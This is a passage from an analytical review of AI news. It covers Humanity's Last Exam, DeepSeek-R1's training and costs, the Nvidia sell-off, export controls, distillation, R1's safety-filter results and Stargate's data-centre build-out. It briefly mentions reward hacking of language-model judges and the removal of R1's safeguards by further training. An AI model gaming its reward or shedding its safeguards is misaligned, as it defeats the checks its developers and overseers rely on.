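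Refusals also make the scores harder to compare. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and still scored 53%. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives it 55.5% with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes safeguards in Fable 5.1 that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so such a model can lose points on questions it may be able to answer.

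### What a high score means

If the organisers' estimated error rate of 15.4% is right, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 85% because of mistakes in the answer key, and probably a little less if Alibaba's repairs are all sound. A score of 70% is therefore much closer to the maximum than it looks, while a score of 95% would be a reason to suspect that the model had learned the answer key, including its mistakes. The private set exists to catch this, but in August 2025 Scale AI was not publishing results from it, so outsiders could not compare public and private scores.

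Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on the exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and knowledge of cutting-edge science, but would not alone suggest "autonomous research capabilities" or artificial general intelligence. Issue 46 included a shorter form of this caveat. The exam consists of precise questions that somebody has already solved, while a researcher has to find a question worth asking, notice when an approach is failing, and judge an answer without an answer key.

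## DeepSeek-R1, Stargate and the demand for computing power

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate the next day. R1 was evidence that a company could build a leading model cheaply, while Stargate's backers planned to spend $500 billion on data centres. A week after R1's release, investors concluded that spending on that scale was inconsistent with such low development costs.

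### How DeepSeek made R1

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a language model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because it consists of many smaller networks ("experts") and sends each token to a few of them. Training and running V3 therefore takes much less computing power than its size suggests.

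DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), begins with an experimental model called R1-Zero. The company made it from the base version of V3 through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek skipped the usual first step of showing the model worked examples because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

R1-Zero was trained on questions whose answers a program could check. A maths answer had to match the answer key, and code had to pass a set of tests. The model was also rewarded for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but the reasoning itself was not scored. DeepSeek did not use another language model to judge these answers, because a model in long training tends to exploit such a judge's flaws.

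R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training method compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (The sample version of the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5.) Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

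If three of the four answers are right, the wrong one gets −1.73 and the others get +0.58, so the rarer result gets more weight. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The full formula also limits how much one update can change the model. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict rewards. Comparing answers within a group removes that need.

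DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025, the *Nature* version) reports that the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Some of the improvement came from doubling the maximum length of an answer, a change DeepSeek made at training step 8,200 of 10,400, when accuracy jumped.

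R1-Zero was hard to read, switched between English and Chinese, and was weak at general writing. DeepSeek fixed this in four further stages, starting again from V3's base version:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and V3 had rewritten in a more natural style. The AIME score at this point was only 59.0%.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The score rose to 74.0%.
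3. It collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, mostly from the resulting model, added 200,000 on writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. The score reached 78.1%.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. Here DeepSeek did need language models as judges, so it used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps to limit reward hacking.

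| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 30.1% | 47.0% |

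DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. Issue 47 called R1 comparable to o1 in mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning. The comparison is fair for mathematics and programming contests but a little generous for science. R1 was far behind o1 on factual recall.

### What the "$6 million" paid for

The famous figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran for V3's final training and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It calculated R1's cost the same way but did not publish it until September 2025, with the *Nature* paper.

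| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

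The two totals add up to about $5.9 million. They leave out salaries, failed experiments and earlier research, and they assume a rental price of $2 an hour, although DeepSeek used its own data centres for most of this work. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. High-Flyer and DeepSeek share these servers and also use them for trading and serving customers, so this figure is not the cost of R1 either.

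The chip hours themselves are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general formula to V3's size and training data and gets about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Training V3 in so few hours was still impressive. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a comparable or weaker model, at 30.8 million hours on better chips.

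Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the January paper to hide how many chips it had. According to the figures published later, R1's training used 512 chips and about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's. That gives their theory little support, although these figures also cover only the successful runs.

In Issue 47, the Center for AI Safety carefully attributed the $6 million to V3's computing power and warned that it was not the full cost. Many others were less careful. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said in its subheading that DeepSeek had made R1 for $300,000, and explained only further down that this came on top of the cost of V3.

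### The sell-off of 27 January

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January, erasing $589 billion of its market value. According to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, this was the largest one-day loss for any company in US history, more than double the previous record.

Investors who sold reasoned that if DeepSeek could match o1 with a few thousand second-rate chips, American companies had ordered far more than they needed. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor described a fear of "peak spending on GPUs", the chips that do most AI work. The same reasoning applied to all data-centre suppliers. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported that the power company Constellation Energy lost 20% and its competitor Vistra more than a quarter, both larger falls than Nvidia's.

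V3's cost had been public for a month by then, and R1 had been out for a week, but DeepSeek drew more attention over the weekend as its app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. Cantor's analysts thought the sellers were wrong and that cheaper AI would increase the industry's demand for compute.

### Issue 47's case for compute and export controls

Katzke and Hendrycks agreed with Cantor. They argued that R1 was cheap because the expensive work was already done: DeepSeek had V3, and OpenAI had shown with o1 that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked. Reasoning models could also use much more compute, through longer training, longer answers and many copies running at once. Katzke and Hendrycks saw no clear limit to how much compute would be worth paying for.

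The newsletter concluded from this that export controls still mattered, because more chips would let American companies build better models and deploy them more widely. It quoted a commentary from the think tank RAND, which argued that the US should be glad DeepSeek had 2,000 H800s and not 200,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. It also conceded that China would have very capable models whatever the US did.

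The newsletter doesn't give enough support for its argument from the value of compute to export controls. Compute can be valuable even if the controls on it fail, and they could fail in at least three ways.

- **Better algorithms can replace chips.** *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats V3 as proof that controls cannot completely stop China from building near-frontier models. This is true, but a company with more chips can use the same algorithms. Patel and colleagues noted that AI companies tend to spend such savings on more capable models.
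- **Chips get through.** High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s before any restrictions existed. Nvidia then designed the H800 to comply with the first rules, and it remained legal to sell to China until 2023. Patel and colleagues counted over a million H20s, its successor for the Chinese market, made in nine months. V3 was therefore never a test of strict controls.
- **Models leak through their answers.** A company can train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation, and so benefit from compute it never had.

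DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, gave the best evidence for the newsletter's view. He said that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### Compute spending and chip sales since then

The newsletter was right about demand for compute, and the sellers were wrong. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, twice that of a year earlier, with about 93% from data centres, according to Xinhua. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026, Fortune reported that they planned to spend up to $740 billion that year.

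This happened while AI became much cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The sellers expected falling costs to shrink the market, but it grew. It is still unclear whether all this compute will pay for itself. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

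The evidence on export controls is much weaker. The United States never enforced the Diffusion Framework, which would have tightened the controls. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. A year later, Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported.

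China has stayed close under these leaky controls. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. A short lag could mean that the controls achieved little, or that China would have caught up entirely without them. The lag also does not measure how many copies of a model each country can run, which was half of the newsletter's argument.

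### Distillation

According to Issue 47, DeepSeek "may have used" OpenAI's models to train its own. Patel and colleagues were more confident that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. During *Nature*'s review, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. But they acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers on purpose.

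The denial is credible where it concerns R1's reasoning. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method worked without OpenAI's examples. Outsiders cannot settle the question because DeepSeek has not published its training data, so "may have" was the right wording.

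DeepSeek also showed how well distillation works by openly distilling its own model. It fine-tuned six small models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's 800,000 training examples, and they became much better at reasoning without any reinforcement learning of their own.

In September 2026, three US security agencies made a broader accusation that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had carried out "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls do not block the cheapest way to catch up. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it is better suited to following closely than to taking the lead.

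### R1 without its safety filter

Issue 47 warned that hackers who run R1 privately are hard to track, and that open-weight models are less resistant to misuse. DeepSeek's own safety tests support the second warning. On its website, the company screens conversations for risky keywords and has V3 review the ones it flags. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without this filter.

| Model | Unsafe answers |
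|---|---|
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% |
| o1 | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% |
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% |

The 1,120 test questions ranged from drug manufacturing to family ethics, so a 25% rate does not mean that R1 helped with a quarter of requests for weapons. R1 was not much worse than GPT-4o, a widely used closed model. The larger difference is that OpenAI can add protections to GPT-4o later, while DeepSeek cannot recall R1, which users had downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that further training could remove R1's remaining safeguards, and that better reasoning made its dangerous answers more practical to carry out.

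### Stargate's pledges

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January with the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the software company Oracle. Those three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, were the first investors. SoftBank took charge of the finances and OpenAI of operations. The investors said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately".

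Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, wrote within hours that Stargate's backers did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site. Issue 46 reported Musk's claim without mentioning his conflict of interest.

### What Stargate has built

Land clearing at that first site, in Abilene, Texas, began in May 2024, almost eight months before Stargate was announced, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. The developer Crusoe built eight buildings there. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

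| Date (estimated) | Buildings operating | Power for computing equipment | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

Oracle confirmed the first six buildings in September. Epoch AI projected the date for the last two from the pace of earlier construction. The complete site has the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

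OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts of total power, but moved the extra capacity to other locations. Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found six other US sites under development in April 2026: two more in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. None was operating yet, and most should be complete in late 2028. Together with Abilene, they would use more than 9 gigawatts, close to New York City's peak demand. At least three will burn natural gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Local opposition could still interfere, and Lordstown, Ohio, has already banned future data centres.

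Abilene's cost gives a rough idea of what the full pledge would buy:

- $31.2 billion / 0.824 gigawatts ≈ $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment
- $500 billion / $38 billion ≈ 13 gigawatts, or 16 sites the size of Abilene

The 9 gigawatts for the seven sites also include cooling and other overheads. Measured that way, Abilene uses 1.2 gigawatts and cost $26 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, all seven sites would cost about $235 billion, less than half of the $500 billion pledge. Later chips may well cost more per gigawatt, which would bring the total closer to the pledge. If they don't, reaching it would take about twice as much construction as Epoch AI counted in April.

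The promise of "$100 billion immediately" looks worse. On the first anniversary of the announcement, Stargate's operating buildings in the United States represented $7.8 billion of investment. The partners had committed more than that, since the figure leaves out construction in progress and chips on order, but the figure is hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of "immediately". Musk had a point about how quickly the money would be spent, but he was wrong if he meant that the partners could not pay for large data centres. Much of the money also did not have to come from SoftBank, the company he singled out, because under the 2025 plans Oracle would own the hardware at five of the seven sites and SoftBank at two.
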